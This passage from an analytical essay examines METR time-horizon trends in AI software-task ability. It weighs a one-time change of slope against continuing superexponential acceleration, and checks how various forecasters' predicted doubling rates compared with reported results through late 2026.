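The break could also be an effect of measuring ability in human minutes, because tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found this in October 2026 by fitting a flexible curve to the TH1.1 results of 26 AI systems, instead of assuming, as METR does, that difficulty rises steadily with human time. The flexible curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's method did on all 12 of their measures, mainly because it described systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes more accurately.

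Their curve implies that a system with a four-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar chances of success on tasks of any length, so a small improvement is enough to get from one to the other. If AI ability had improved at a constant rate, the horizon would have risen sharply as models passed through this range and then returned to its earlier pace of growth. The best models passed through it between early 2023 and late 2024, so at first sight the timing fits.

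But growth didn't return to its old pace once models passed 30 minutes. The horizon has doubled about every three and a half months since o1, and Nguyen and Fithian's method gives nearly the same results as METR's for the strongest systems. The climb past 30 minutes wasn't especially fast either. It took 21 months to get from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to o1's 38, with almost no progress for more than half of that time.

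Nguyen and Fithian's direct ability scores, which don't depend on converting results into minutes, fall almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale. The remaining scatter is about 6% of the spread between systems. Stretching or shifting a scale can't create a bend, so any bend in METR's horizons must also appear in the ability scores. METR also assumes that difficulty rises steadily, which smooths over the flat stretch and kept its horizons from rising sharply there.

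The flat stretch makes individual horizons from the GPT-4 era doubtful and might move the apparent date of the break by some months, but it can't have produced the faster growth since 2025. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth itself.

### One change of slope or continuing acceleration

With a one-time change of slope, the doubling time falls, say from seven months to four, and then stays there. On a logarithmic chart, this looks like two straight lines that meet. With superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps falling, so the line keeps curving upwards. Both patterns are consistent with faster growth than before, but they lead to very different forecasts of when AI will be able to do long tasks.

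Moss fitted four kinds of growth to TH1.1 results up to GPT-5.2, and all four fitted about equally well.

| Assumed growth | 50% horizon of one month | 50% horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic (growth keeps accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law (can accelerate or slow down) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Saturating (levels off) | Almost never | Almost never |

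These dates apply to a calendar month of about 730 hours. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, a working month of 167 hours would arrive about nine months before September 2028. The accelerating and steady curves reach a one-month horizon less than a year apart, but they reach a 125-year horizon, close to what some versions of the AI Futures Project's model require, more than two years apart.

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, as in the superexponential version of the AI 2027 forecast. The method starts with a range of plausible dates and narrows it if the data favour some dates over others. The range didn't change, so METR's results up to the end of 2025 contained no information about when that date would come.

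Older models provide some evidence for a single change of slope, because when Moss added them, none of the smooth curves followed the kink well. A cause that had built up gradually since 2019 should have produced a gradual bend, while a new training method could produce a sudden one. However, Moss didn't fit two straight lines to the full record, and a METR researcher replying to the analysis guessed that a steady exponential or a slightly accelerating curve would fit it best.

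The 2026 models allow another rough test of whether growth was steady or accelerating. Between o1 in December 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon doubled about every 3.8 months. At that rate, it would have reached about 33 hours in September 2026. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, as the AI 2027 forecasters assumed in their superexponential case, it would have reached about 74 hours. The reported horizon for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week, or 40 hours. That is closer to steady growth, but it can't rule out either version, because METR's usual error is a factor of two in each direction and hours on TH2 may not match hours on TH1.1.

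Horizon growth has not accelerated as much as some other measures. If the growth rate had doubled in late 2025, as METR estimates the rate of Anthropic's overall progress did, the horizon would have passed 200 hours by September. The comparison is loose because GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's model and a capability index need not grow at the same rate as horizons. Cotra argues that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. So far, this argument depends on evidence from inside Anthropic, and the horizon record doesn't support it.

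Longer tasks may not settle the matter. If difficulty levels off beyond 30 hours, steady gains in ability could make task duration in hours grow faster and faster. If difficulty rises more steeply, the same gains would look like a slowdown. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the usual straight-line fit wouldn't reveal either change.

Such levelling off could be real rather than a measurement error. It would follow if very long projects need few new skills, which is the main argument for superexponential growth.

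Greenblatt accepted this argument for the long run, but thought it unlikely to matter much before AI could do one-month tasks at 80% success. The data up to August 2025 still fitted an ordinary exponential well, and people seem to need extra skills to go from a week's work to several months' work. Greenblatt also expected AI to acquire fully general skills at longer task lengths than people do.

### How the forecasts of the rate fared

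Greenblatt's fast scenario for 2025 assumed that companies would greatly scale up reinforcement learning and get their largest training runs to work well. In that scenario, models would reach an eight-hour horizon by August, but none did until Claude Opus 4.6 the following February. Reinforcement learning did bring fast progress, but not as suddenly as the scenario required.

After GPT-5, Greenblatt expected slower growth, with the 50% horizon doubling about every 170 days for the next two years or so. That would put the horizon at two working weeks around the start of 2028. Greenblatt also lowered the estimated probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

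The forecast that horizons would double every 170 days now looks too slow at 50% success. Starting from GPT-5's TH1.1 result, it implies a horizon of about 18 hours in September 2026, less than half the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra. At the pace reported from TH2, a two-week horizon would arrive around the start of 2027, a year early. At 80% success, the forecast was close at first, with the horizon doubling every 161 days between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but including Claude Mythos Preview shortens the average doubling time since GPT-5 to 96 days.

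That is the pace Greenblatt calculated AI would need to reach one-month tasks at 80% success by the start of 2028, an outcome given a probability of about 25%. Because of Mythos Preview, task duration now needs to double every 110 days to get there. The outcome is more likely than it looked in August 2025, though most of the evidence comes from a single model.

GPT-5 also led some readers to dismiss the AI 2027 forecast too confidently. A reply to tdo's post of GPT-5's results called its 25-minute 80% horizon strong evidence against the scenario's superexponential curve, which showed four hours at the end of 2025. The reader was right about that curve, since GPT-5.2 reached only 55 minutes that December. But the published graph contained an error, and by April progress had proved slightly faster than the 4.5-month doubling time the forecasters had actually started from.

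*METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, made the clearest forecast that the fast growth would end. It predicted that in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of companies' computing budgets, horizons would stop growing tenfold a year. Reinforcement learning could then grow only about as fast as the whole budget. For example, if reinforcement learning uses 1% of the computing power for training a model, using ten times as much adds only 9% to the total, but the next tenfold increase nearly doubles the total.

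One of the post's trend lines returned to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. The rate reported from TH2 in November was still much faster, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. Growth could have slowed recently without the fitted rate showing it, because a trend fitted to many models responds slowly and Mythos Preview's horizon is uncertain. If that horizon was 16 hours, growth to 40 hours by September was a doubling about every 3.8 months. If it was 30 hours, growth was much slower than the old seven-month trend. The forecast also covers 2027, so it hasn't failed yet.

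The post also allowed for the opposite outcome, in which AI speeds up research enough to keep progress fast. Its guess was that AI would roughly double the pace of companies' research when horizons reached about six months, in early 2028. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests a speedup close to that by autumn 2026, when the longest reported horizon was about a week. A forecaster can therefore be roughly right about how fast horizons grow and still expect AI to speed up research later than it does.

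The faster rate supports forecasters who gave extra weight to recent models. METR's alternative forecast of March 2025, based only on models from 2024 and early 2025, is on course, while its main forecast is too slow. The AI 2027 forecasters' starting rate, a compromise between the long-run and recent trends, was also close. Kokotajlo was right in 2023 that growth would accelerate. One of his reasons, the transfer of skill from short tasks to long ones, may partly explain the acceleration, but the other, AI's help with research, became important only later.

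Forecasts that extended the seven-month doubling trend have underestimated progress on software tasks. Ngo's 2023 forecast, equivalent to a doubling every 165 days, came closer. It matches TH1.0's estimate for models since 2023 but falls just outside TH1.1's interval of 107 to 161 days.

The disagreement over superexponential growth remains open. In August 2025, Greenblatt gave a 10 to 15% chance that superexponential growth would make doubling times average about 85 days until AI could do one-month tasks at 80% success, and reported that Kokotajlo's estimate was about 35%. Doubling times have averaged 96 days at 80% success from GPT-5 to Mythos Preview, and about 113 days at 50% success from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Reaching the 85-day average would require growth to speed up further, and a faster average alone wouldn't show that superexponential growth was the cause.
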